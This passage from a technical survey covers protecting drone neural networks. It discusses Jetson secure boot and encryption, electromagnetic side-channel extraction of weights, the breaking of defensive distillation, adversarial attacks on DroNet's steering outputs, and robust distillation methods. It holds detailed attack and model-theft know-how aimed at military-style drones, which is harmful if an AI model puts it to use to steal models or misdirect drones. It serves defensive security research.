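Nvidia supplies several protections for Jetson boards, but the drone builder has to set them up. Most of them rely on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature for a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. On a fully protected board, starting the drone involves five steps:

1. Code built permanently into the chip checks the signature on the bootloader, the program that starts everything else. It checks this against information about the builder's keys in tiny fuses that the builder can write only once. Nvidia's *Secure Boot* calls the built-in code the root of trust.
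2. The bootloader uses a separate set of keys to check the core of the operating system. The builder has to enable this step too, because the protection based on the fuses ends at the bootloader.
3. A small program derives the passphrase for the encrypted disk. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a secure area that ordinary programs can't enter. On Jetson boards, software called OP-TEE provides this area, as Nvidia's *OP-TEE* explains.
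4. The passphrase unlocks the key to the disk. From then on, the operating system decrypts data whenever a program reads it.
5. The flight software loads the network's weights into working memory and runs the network.

The first two steps protect against altered software. Someone who recovers a drone can't install a modified bootloader and send the drone back into service, because the chip won't run that bootloader. Signed updates extend this protection to later software, and the bootloader also checks the signatures on update packages, according to OE4T, a community project for building Jetson software. Nvidia also offers rollback protection, which stops anyone from reinstalling an older version with known flaws. On its newer Jetson Thor boards, the builder can register 16 signing keys and cancel up to 15 of them, for example after a theft.

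Signing a model file doesn't keep the model secret, because a signed file is as readable as an unsigned one. Checking the operating system's core also doesn't automatically cover weights stored elsewhere on the disk, so a builder who wants to detect tampered weights has to add a check for them.

Encrypted storage keeps its contents secret while the drone is switched off. Nvidia's *Disk Encryption Concepts* describes a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, which is far too long to guess. By default, the passphrase depends on a secret key, the chip's ID and the disk's ID, so a disk moved to another board stays locked. But an attacker who breaks into one drone may not need to break into the others, since a fleet often carries the same weights.

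The main weakness is that the disk unlocks without anybody typing a password. A drone needs this, particularly if it has to restart without a radio link, but it also means that if an enemy repairs and charges a captured drone, they can turn it on and it will decrypt its own disk. Nvidia lists two threats that disk encryption cannot stop: a security hole in a running program and a stolen login. Either one would let an attacker read the model through the drone's own software.

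The trusted execution environment makes the passphrase harder to steal. Once the disk is open, the trusted program can refuse further requests until the next restart, so an intruder who arrives later can't obtain the passphrase by asking for it. Nvidia calls this step crucial. But in this design, the trusted execution environment protects only the key. The network normally runs outside it, on the graphics processor, with decrypted weights in ordinary memory.

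An enemy who cannot get into the software can still show pictures to the running drone, record how it reacts, and could then train a student model on those reactions. An online service can limit how many queries a user makes, but a captured drone has no server to enforce a limit. The copy would probably be rough, because the drone's movements reveal much less than the model's output probabilities. Recovering the actual weights from a locked but running drone takes a different method.

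### Recovering weights from a chip's emissions

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2025) showed that the electromagnetic emissions of Jetson boards reveal the weights of neural networks running on them. Earlier side-channel attacks on graphics processors had recovered only a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers.

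The attack relies on the way a chip does arithmetic. A convolutional layer, the basic building block of many image networks, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The chip can't do this all at once, so it keeps a running total, or partial sum:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ × xⱼ

Here xⱼ is an input, wⱼ is its weight, and sⱼ is the total after adding their product. When the new total overwrites the old one, some stored bits flip. The emission tends to be stronger when more bits flip.

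Suppose the total so far is 4, or 0100 in binary, and the next input is 3. If the weight is 1, the new total is 7, or 0111, and two bits flip. If the weight is 2, the new total is 10, or 1010, and three bits flip. An attacker who knows the input and the old total can predict the number of flips for every possible weight. One measurement is not enough to identify the weight, because the chip does many other calculations at the same time. But over hundreds of thousands of measurements with different inputs, the predictions for the correct weight match the signal better than the rest. The attacker then knows the new total and can move on to the next weight.

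Partial sums make the attack feasible because they let the attacker guess a filter's weights one at a time. For a filter with nine 8-bit weights, this takes at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses. Without partial sums, the attacker would have to guess all nine weights together, and there are 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible combinations.

Horvath and colleagues tested the attack on EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier, in a slightly modified form.

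| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Layers recovered | First two | First only |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align measurements | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

EfficientNet-B0 normally has about 5.3 million parameters, so even the better result covers less than 0.2% of the network. The recovered layers would not reproduce its behaviour. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the computing resources to extract a whole model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

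This physical attack targeted the kind of computer that drones carry, but not one on a drone. The network was not a distilled model, and it was untrained, with random weights. The lack of training probably matters little in principle, since the method recovers weights whether or not they are useful.

### What the attacker needs

Horvath and colleagues assume that the software is secure, so their attack is relevant to a board with all the protections described above. But they also assume that the attacker has unrestricted physical access to the running device and a second, identical board on which to study how the same architecture behaves.

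Knowing the architecture is the easiest of these conditions to meet. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to tell 15 popular image networks apart by the emissions of a Jetson Nano. It was right 99% of the time and needed only one measurement of an unknown network. The test setup was favourable, because the researchers slowed the chip to less than a tenth of its usual top speed and the classifier could choose only among designs it had already seen. For many distilled models, an attacker wouldn't need this step, because a student from a public family such as Qwen3-VL has a published architecture. The attacker only has to work out which model the builder used.

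The attacker also has to know the network's input and, for most 8-bit weights, choose it. This was simple in the laboratory, where the researchers controlled the boards. On a locked drone, an attacker would have to feed images in through the camera or its connection, and know exactly how the flight software resizes and adjusts each image before it reaches the network. Nobody has shown this on a captured drone, and it could be a bigger obstacle than the calculation.

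Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access and information leakage. This advice is reasonable for a camera in a locked building, but a drone builder can't prevent physical access to a drone that crashes behind enemy lines.

### The cost of extraction by model size

The attacker collects measurements only once for each device, and can then divide the calculations among many machines. These machines are ordinary computers with graphics cards, so a hundred of them don't require a hundred captured drones. Leaving out the days spent on measurement, the time is

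time = number of weights × 5 minutes / number of machines

The table applies this to models of different sizes.

| Weights | Example of a network this size | One machine | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | Largest version of PULP-Frontnet | 2.9 years | 10 days |
| 2.5 million | MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier | 24 years | 87 days |
| 10 million | | 95 years | 347 days |
| 256 million | The language-guided model of Williams and colleagues | 2,400 years | 24 years |
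| 1 billion | The navigation model of Liu and colleagues | 9,500 years | 95 years |

The examples only illustrate size. PULP-Frontnet, for instance, runs on a different processor, and nobody has tried the attack on it.

For 8-bit networks, the figures are also far too optimistic for the attacker. The five-minute rate comes from the first layer of a network with a single input channel, where each partial sum depends on one weight. In deeper layers, the chip adds four products in one instruction, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The 16-bit attack tested about 35,000 candidates in six minutes. At that rate, one machine would take roughly 500 days to test every candidate for one group of four 8-bit weights.

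Horvath and colleagues suggest a way around this. If three of the four inputs are zero, only one weight affects the sum. They show that this works for a layer that receives its inputs directly. For deeper layers, the attacker would have to find or construct images that produce zeros in the right places inside the network, and it is not yet known whether that works in practice.

The 16-bit version doesn't have this problem, because in every layer each partial sum depends on one weight. Recovering a network's 300,000 weights at six minutes each would take 3.4 years on one machine, or about 12 days on a hundred. Quantisation to 8 bits, which hardly weakened the best printed patches, may therefore offer some protection against this kind of theft. This protection is a side effect of how the chip groups its multiplications, and a different chip might group them differently.

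Extraction time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher takes about a hundredth of the time to copy. A state could plausibly extract a student with a few hundred thousand or a few million weights within months if it solved the problems with inputs and deeper layers. Extracting a language-model student with a billion weights or more would take a human lifetime even with a hundred machines, so an attacker would do better to look for a flaw in the drone's software or download the public model the student came from.

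### Kraken

BarraCUDA attacked the graphics processor's general-purpose cores, but larger networks mostly use Tensor Cores, which are designed specifically for multiplying matrices. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores on the Jetson Orin Nano.

Tensor Cores do more calculations at once, which adds noise to the signal of any single one. Kraken extracts information from some of this noise. A graphics processor runs calculations in groups of 32 threads, and many threads in a group use the same weight with different inputs. Kraken therefore predicts the combined number of flipped bits for 16 results at a time. It also combines signals from different moments, because a convolutional layer reuses each weight as it moves across the image.

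With these methods, Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. The average number of measurements is unclear, since the paper gives both 300,000 and 100,000. For one weight, combining three moments reduced the number to about 10,000. The paper contrasts its average with the millions of measurements that BarraCUDA required, which somewhat overstates the improvement. In the BarraCUDA work, the team had reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights, and the millions were upper limits or concerned 16-bit weights. Matching that average on Tensor Cores, at a higher clock speed, is still an advance.

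Kraken doesn't solve the problem of grouped weights, since its attack again set three of every four inputs to zero. It targeted only the first layer of a two-layer network. Kraken also gives no calculation time per weight, so its results can't replace the five minutes in the table. It describes extracting a full model as challenging, largely because of the computing power required. Like BarraCUDA, this part of the work tested a physical attack on drone-type hardware, but not on a drone or a distilled model.

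Theft would be faster if the attacker already had most of the weights. Developers often adapt a public language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. A matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million weights, and a typical LoRA addition to it might have 32,768. At five minutes per weight, one machine would need 114 days to steal the addition, compared with 40 years for the full matrix. Many drone builders start from public models, so this shortcut could work against them.

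The five-minute rate is again a best case for the attacker. Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding one weight in a language model could take up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) guesses. An attacker also can't set a language model's inputs to zero, because each word fragment has a fixed numerical form. Builders can merge the additions into the original weights before installing the model, and the attacker would then have to work out the changes from the merged numbers.

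The researchers also measured emissions from a distance. They ran the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, and placed an antenna a metre away behind glass. After two million measurements, they tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices, assuming that the attacker already knew the seven preceding weights. The correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They say the attack has limited practical use, and the result is not evidence that anyone can read a model from a drone flying past.

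### Countermeasures on paper

BarraCUDA and Kraken both discuss two methods from cryptography that change the calculation itself, but neither paper tests any countermeasure. Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker no longer knows which weight is in use at a given moment. Masking combines the data with random numbers during the calculation and removes their effect at the end, so the emissions no longer correlate with the true values. Horvath and colleagues warn that masking slows the calculation, possibly too much for real-time systems.

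The study also proposes a simpler change for 16-bit networks. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, after adding up all the products. If the chip started its running total with the bias instead of zero, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which would raise the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. This change would not work for the 8-bit networks in the study, because their biases have a different number format from the running total.

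According to Horváth and colleagues, metal shielding would stop the emissions from reaching a distant antenna. It is much less useful on a captured drone, because an attacker with enough time can remove it. Horváth and colleagues suggest a custom architecture, which would make the network harder to identify from its emissions. A builder who distils a model can design one fairly easily, since a student need not have the same structure as its teacher. The builder would, however, give up the convenience of starting from a public student model.

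Shuffling, masking and the more demanding approach of computing on encrypted data would all keep working after capture because they are part of the calculation. But a drone that must answer several times a second has little time for any of them. Neither group measured how much these defenses slow down a network on a Jetson or how many more measurements they force an attacker to collect, and a builder would need to know both.

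## Defensive distillation tried on a drone navigation network

A network that resists adversarial examples would stay useful even after an enemy had copied its weights. Defensive distillation was an early attempt to train such a network. Its name still causes confusion because the method doesn't make a model smaller.

### A student the same size as its teacher

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). A developer trains a network on ordinary labels at a high temperature, records its soft labels for the training images, and trains a second network on those soft labels at the same temperature. The second network then runs at a temperature of 1. Both networks have the same design and size because the aim was "resilience instead of compression".

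Training on ordinary labels pushes a network towards complete certainty, even about a handwritten 8 that looks like a 3. Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to remove this pressure and make the network respond more smoothly to small changes in an image. Most attacks of the time used gradients to find the pixels that most affected the output, so smaller gradients should have made these attacks harder.

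Distillation appeared to stop most attacks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an attack that could change up to 112 pixels succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the protection came from the high temperature, since the attack on MNIST still succeeded 91% of the time after distillation at a temperature of 1.

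Papernot and colleagues also considered an attacker who knew about the defence. They wrote that "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

### Why the gradients almost vanish

The softmax formula shows where the small gradients come from. If *x* is the brightness of one pixel, the gradient of the probability of class *i* is

∂pᵢ/∂x = (pᵢ / T) × Σⱼ pⱼ × (∂zᵢ/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x)

Papernot and colleagues argued that raising T shrinks this gradient if the logits stay the same, and that the trained weights keep the low sensitivity when T returns to 1. But the logits grow during training, because a network needs logits about 100 times as large to give a confident answer at T = 100. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the average size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

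At T = 1, logits this large give one class a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. The gradient then nearly disappears, because every term in the sum contains a probability close to zero except the term for class *i*, where the bracket is zero.

The truck photograph from the first section shows why this doesn't make the network safer. Suppose brightening part of the image by one unit raises the "bus" logit by 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. The table compares an ordinary network with a distilled one whose logits are exactly 100 times as large.

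| | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for truck, bus and tree | 5, 3, 0 | 500, 300, 0 |
| Effect of one unit on the "bus" logit | +0.5 | +50 |
| Gradient of the "truck" probability at T = 1 | −0.05 | About −7 × 10⁻⁸⁶ |
| Brightening at which "bus" draws level with "truck" | 4 units | 4 units |

The distilled network's gap is 100 times as wide, but each unit of brightening narrows it by 100 times as much, so the same altered image fools both networks. An attack that follows gradients still fails on the distilled network, because the gradient is smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive number 32-bit arithmetic can store, and rounds to zero. The attacker's software then finds no direction to change the image, even though a small change would fool the network.

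Papernot and colleagues' own measurements fit this explanation. The distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother network.

### How Carlini and Wagner defeated it

The remedy was to divide the distilled network's logits by T before applying the softmax. In the table, this turns 500, 300 and 0 back into 5, 3 and 0, and the gradient returns to −0.05. With this change and two smaller ones, Carlini and Wagner's version of the original attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average, compared with a success rate of 86% against an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the higher rate doesn't mean that distillation made the network more vulnerable.

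Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks, all of which succeeded on 100% of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the average size of the change rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a bigger difference than the "slightly worse" performance the paper describes. However, a change of 0.60 is equivalent to shifting each colour value by only about 1% of its range.

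Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the size of the change the new attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). The defence made the older attack fail without making the network more stable.

In another test, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network and showed them to the distilled one. Examples that fooled the ordinary network by a wide enough margin fooled the distilled one every time, though the margin had to be wider than for transfer between two ordinary networks. Hiding the gradients of a drone's network is therefore little help if the attacker can train or download a similar model.

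Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount, still failed after they divided the logits by T. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted version of this method could get past defensive distillation, so an attacker doesn't need Carlini and Wagner's more elaborate methods.

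### Papernot and McDaniel's replies

In July 2016, the same month as the first break, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. The result doesn't answer the objection, because the attack relies on the gradients that distillation hides, and they did not test Carlini and Wagner's modified attack.

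*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence. It attributed this partly to attacks transferring from undefended models and partly to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients an attack needs without correcting the model's errors.

Papernot and McDaniel also proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1. It runs the first network several times on each training image with random parts switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. The second network learns an extra "outlier" class for images on which the first was uncertain. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the new version correctly classified or flagged many adversarial examples with small changes, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Attacks computed on other models did about as well as attacks computed on the defended model itself,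 which suggests that the defense wasn't just hiding the model's gradients. Some attacks still worked, and they called the evaluation preliminary. Handwritten digits are also very different from a drone's camera images.

### DroNet: from an image to a turn

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied defensive distillation to drones in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, several years after attacks had defeated it on classifiers. They attacked DroNet, an eight-layer network with about 320,000 weights, and then tried to protect it. Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018), in *DroNet*, had used images from cars and bicycles to train the network to fly through city streets.

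From each camera image, DroNet outputs a steering value *s* between −1 and 1 and a collision probability *c*. The flight software combines them with its previous commands to set a speed *v* and a turning angle *θ*:

v = 0.3 × previous v + 0.7 × (1 − c) × maximum speed

θ = 0.5 × previous θ + 0.5 × 90° × s

When a drone has stopped in front of a wall because *c* is 1, an attack that changes *c* to 0 sets the commanded speed to 70% of maximum after one image and 91% after two. An attack that instead adds 0.25 to *s* for every image soon shifts the commanded turn 22.5 degrees away from the correct one. Averaging with earlier commands, like the Kalman filter on the Crazyflie, does little to counter a persistent error.

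Loquercio and colleagues ran the network on a separate computer that received the drone's images over Wi-Fi. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) describes PULP-DroNet, a quantised version that runs on a nano-drone and has the same two outputs.

### Attacking a number instead of a label

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. Steering is a regression problem, so the output is a number on a continuous scale, and almost any change to the image moves it a little. Researchers therefore have to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack.

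In one experiment, *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) used networks that classified steering angles as left, straight or right, so an attack could produce a wrong label. In another, it used networks that predicted the angle, and measured the mean squared error. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) counted an attack on a car's steering network as successful if it moved the output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. A higher threshold lowers the success rate even when the attack and the network stay the same.

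Regression also removes the basis of the original defence. A steering value has no softmax, so there are no class probabilities to soften and no temperature to raise. Papernot and colleagues had warned that extending their method beyond classification was not trivial. Deng and colleagues' solution was to train the student to match the teacher's steering output and the activity of its last hidden layer:

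L = average of [ |f(x) − g(x)| + λ × ‖h(x) − k(x)‖ ]

Here *f* and *g* are the outputs of the teacher and student, *h* and *k* are their hidden activities, and λ weights the second part. Deng and colleagues call λ a temperature, but it isn't used as a divisor and doesn't enlarge the logits. Neither the original explanation of the defence nor Carlini and Wagner's way around it applies directly to this version, so it needs separate evidence.

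The evidence from cars is mixed. In one network, distillation cut the success rate of the weakest of five attacks from about 60% to about 10%. It also helped against one attack that searches for a separate change to each image, but not against the other three, two of which apply a single pattern to every image.

### The attacks on DroNet

Tian and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker who alters the camera images as they travel over Wi-Fi. Marcello (2025) describes two attacks in lecture slides that summarise the paper. The first uses a single quick calculation to disturb both outputs as much as possible. The second searches for the smallest alteration that moves the outputs by a chosen amount. This second attack moved them by at least 0.1 on every image, at least 0.25 on 99.93% of images and at least 1.0 on 89.15%.

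Marcello calls the second attack targeted, giving the example of steering a drone in a specific wrong direction. But the condition in his summary specifies only the combined size of the change in the two outputs. A shift of 0.15 in steering and 0.20 in collision probability would count as 0.25, whichever way the drone turned. Hanfeld and colleagues classify both attacks as untargeted and point out that such an attack might improve the network's output. Their criticism is fair, and it means that the success rates measure how often the attacks disrupt the network's output, not whether an attacker can control the drone.

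Speed is another limit. On a workstation with four graphics cards, the quick attack took about 0.1 seconds per image and the search took 7.4 seconds. DroNet processed 20 images a second in Loquercio and colleagues' tests, so it would have processed almost 150 images before the search finished one. This delay didn't matter in Tian and colleagues' experiments because they used stored images.

An attacker could use the Wi-Fi route against the original DroNet, but not against a model that runs onboard, because its images never leave the drone. Attacking an onboard model would require malicious software on the drone or an object in front of the camera. An object could hardly reproduce these faint alterations or BackWeak's triggers.

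### What the defence achieved

Tian and colleagues tested adversarial training and a distilled DroNet. The distilled network was the same size as the original and was trained with the same kind of loss as Deng and colleagues' networks. The table shows how often the slower attack still changed the outputs by at least 0.25.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.93% | 4.12 hours |
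| Adversarial training | 97.61% | 16.52 hours |
| Distillation, λ = 0.05 | 96.71% | 8.46 hours on average |
| Distillation, λ = 0.1 | 61.24% | 8.46 hours on average |
| Distillation, λ = 0.5 | 73.50% | 8.46 hours on average |
| Distillation, λ = 1.0 | 82.88% | 8.46 hours on average |

Even the best distilled network failed on three in five images. If every successful attack pushed the steering value 0.25 in the same direction and the rest had no effect, the commanded turn would be off by about 14 degrees on average. The best result also depends on choosing λ well. A developer who chose λ by testing against this attack could not be sure that the same value would be best against another.

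Adversarial training probably works better than it appears to here. Tian and colleagues generated attacked images using the original network and then retrained it on them, so the training included no attacks on the updated weights. Marcello adds that the paper is unclear about the training conditions.

The defence was probably not tested against an attack designed to defeat it. The attacker knew the weights, but this was also true in Papernot and colleagues' original tests, and that attack failed until Carlini and Wagner adapted it. Carlini and Wagner recommend finding out why an attack fails, changing it accordingly, and trying adversarial examples computed on an undefended model. Marcello's summary includes neither check and gives defence results only for the slower attack. The 61.24% is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. The drop from 99.93%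 may be partly because the defence made adversarial examples harder to find, as it did with the first distilled classifiers.

This case meets only the first of the three conditions, and only loosely, because the defended DroNet was distilled from a teacher of its own size. The network was designed for drones, but the tests ran on a workstation, and the attacker edited image files.

### Why compression gives no such protection

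Distilling a model to save memory does not protect it from attacks. The teacher is usually trained at a temperature of 1, so its logits are of ordinary size. The student learns to match them at a higher temperature and ends up with logits of roughly the same size. Its gradients don't vanish when the temperature returns to 1, so even the crude attacks that defensive distillation stopped should still work.

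It is less clear whether making a network smaller makes it more vulnerable to attack. Deng and colleagues recommend complex networks where the hardware allows, because their largest, with 68 million weights, resisted the weakest attack best. But size alone doesn't explain the results, since the smallest network, with 6 million weights, resisted that attack better than one with 34 million, and the other four attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against all three.

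Later research separated the two ideas that defensive distillation had combined. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conclusion that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation can pass it from a robust teacher to a student.

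## Training a small model to inherit robustness

A student can only inherit robustness if its teacher has some. Developers usually make a teacher robust through adversarial training, in which they attack the network throughout its training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. The student then has to copy the teacher's behaviour on both attacked and unmodified images, which ordinary distillation doesn't reliably achieve.

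### Adversarial training and small networks

For a network S with weights θ, adversarial training solves one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of CE(y, S(x + δ)) ]

The inner part searches for the alteration δ that does the most damage to an image x with correct label y. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this alteration does little damage. CE is the cross-entropy, and |δ| is the largest change to any single colour value. Most of the experiments on classifiers below set ε to 8/255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

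Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical, so training uses an approximate attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD typically takes ten small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and resets any value that passes the limit to that limit. Training must rerun the attack each time it reuses an image, because the weights have changed. The DroNet experiments did not rerun the attack.

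*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao et al., 2021) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 94.65% of clean test images correctly but none of those attacked with PGD. After adversarial training, it classified 83.38% of clean images and 49.11% of attacked images correctly.

Smaller networks gain less robustness from adversarial training. Zi and colleagues compared three networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs on the clean and altered versions of an image. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. One of the four doesn't use gradients, so AutoAttack can expose defences that only hide gradients, as defensive distillation did. Robust accuracy was 53.08% for a WideResNet with about 46 million weights, 49.23% for a ResNet-18 with 11 million,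 and 47.17% for a MobileNetV2 with 2.3 million.

A robust network has to classify correctly not just each training image but every alteration of it that an attacker is allowed to make. This takes a more intricate boundary between classes than an ordinary network needs, and therefore more capacity. To find the images that exceed a network's capacity, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each design with six robust training methods and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. MobileNetV2 had 8,979 such images out of 50,000, and a WideResNet had 1,559.

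### Adversarially Robust Distillation

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, combined adversarial training with distillation. Their method, ARD, follows from adversarial training if the teacher's soft labels replace the correct label. Let *p* be the teacher's probabilities for the clean image and *q* the student's for the attacked one. The cross-entropy then splits into two parts:

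CE(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of *p*, a measure of the teacher's uncertainty. It doesn't depend on the student's weights, so training only has to reduce the KL divergence. Adding the temperature *T* and the usual term for the correct label gives the ARD loss:

L = a × T² × KL(teacher at T on x ‖ student at T on x + δ) + (1 − a) × CE(y, student at T on x)

As in ordinary distillation, *a* is the weight given to the teacher. PGD finds δ by searching within the limit ε for the change that most increases the student's cross-entropy with the correct label *y*. The distillation term changes only in that the student now receives x + δ, while the teacher still receives x. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the teacher the attacked image too, both clean and robust accuracy fell. Using only clean images for the teacher also lets a developer record its outputs once, before training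 starts.

For the truck photograph from the first section, adversarial training sets a target probability of exactly 1 for "truck", which a network can approach only by widening the gap between its logits indefinitely. An ARD student learns from the teacher's soft labels instead. The teacher's logits were 5 for "truck" and 3 for "bus", so the student reaches its target when its own gap on the attacked image is 2. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove that the target gap is always finite and suggest that this makes training smoother. A finite target may especially suit small networks, since they have little capacity for widening gaps unnecessarily.

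The table shows results for MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Teacher, with its own robust accuracy | Training of the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 0% | Distillation on clean images | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet-18, 44.5% | Distillation on clean images | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Robust ResNet-18, 44.5% | ARD | 79.5% | 50.2% |
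| Robust WideResNet, 56.6% | Distillation on clean images | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Robust WideResNet, 56.6% | ARD | 82.6% | 50.4% |
| None | Adversarial training | 80.5% | 46.9% |

ARD gained about 3.5 points over adversarial training without a teacher. Distillation on clean images sometimes passed on most of the teacher's robustness and sometimes less than half of it. In a similar test by Melis and colleagues, the teacher had 42.48% robust accuracy and the student 0.52%, although both had the same design.

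One student was more robust than its teacher, which is not very surprising because the teacher was weak. The teacher, a robust ResNet-18, was less robust than a much smaller MobileNetV2 trained in the same way. Goldblum and colleagues also found that using ARD to distill the ResNet-18 into a copy of itself raised robust accuracy to 51.2%, so a second round of training with soft labels helps even without a larger teacher.

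For a developer, *a* is the most important setting. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set it to 1, which removes the correct labels. When the student was distilled on clean images from the robust ResNet-18, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.99 cut its robust accuracy from 38.2% to 28.4%, and at 0.5 its robust accuracy was 2.7%. Clean accuracy rose from 77% to 92% at the same time, so a developer who measured only clean accuracy would think the student had improved. In BackWeak, a low teacher weight kept most of the backdoor out of the student. A developer who gives the teacher full weight so that the student inherits its robustness is therefore probably more exposed to any backdoor the teacher contains.

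Training with ARD took 41 hours on one desktop graphics card, the same as adversarial training and eight times as long as distillation on clean images. A faster version, which uses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the weights, took five hours but reached only about 37% robust accuracy. The training method does not change the computation needed to run the student. The MobileNetV2 needed 1.4% of the WideResNet's multiplications and additions for each image.

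### RSLAD: the teacher's labels throughout

ARD still uses the correct label in two places, the attack on the student and the second term of the loss. Zi and colleagues replaced both with the robust teacher's soft labels in a method called RSLAD:

L = (1 − a) × KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x) + a × KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x + δ)

Here δ is the alteration, again within the limit ε, that most increases KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x + δ). The attack moves the student's answer away from the teacher's, and training brings the two closer on both clean and attacked images. The temperature stays at 1 because Zi and colleagues found that robust soft labels work without further softening.

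With a WideResNet teacher, a ResNet-18 student reached 49.19% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack when trained with ARD, and 51.49% with RSLAD. About half a point of the difference came from training RSLAD for 300 passes through the data instead of 200, since ARD reached 49.70% with the longer schedule. ARD did no better on this network than TRADES (49.23%), which needs no teacher. On MobileNetV2, ARD beat TRADES by 1.2 points and RSLAD beat it by 3.0.

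The soft labels have to come from a robust teacher. When Zi and colleagues used RSLAD with soft labels from an ordinary teacher, the student's robust accuracy was only 42.87%. It was 47.88% with labels softened by a fixed formula instead of a teacher. An ordinary teacher's probabilities reflect how classes resemble each other on clean images, which is evidently a poor guide to how the student should classify slightly perturbed versions of those images.

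### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Zi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 student with six teachers of increasing size. The student's robustness rose and then fell as the teachers grew larger, and they attributed the fall to the widening capacity gap between teacher and student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) showed that this explanation is incomplete. Lee and Chung distilled four public teachers into a ResNet-18 with RSLAD and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

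| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% |

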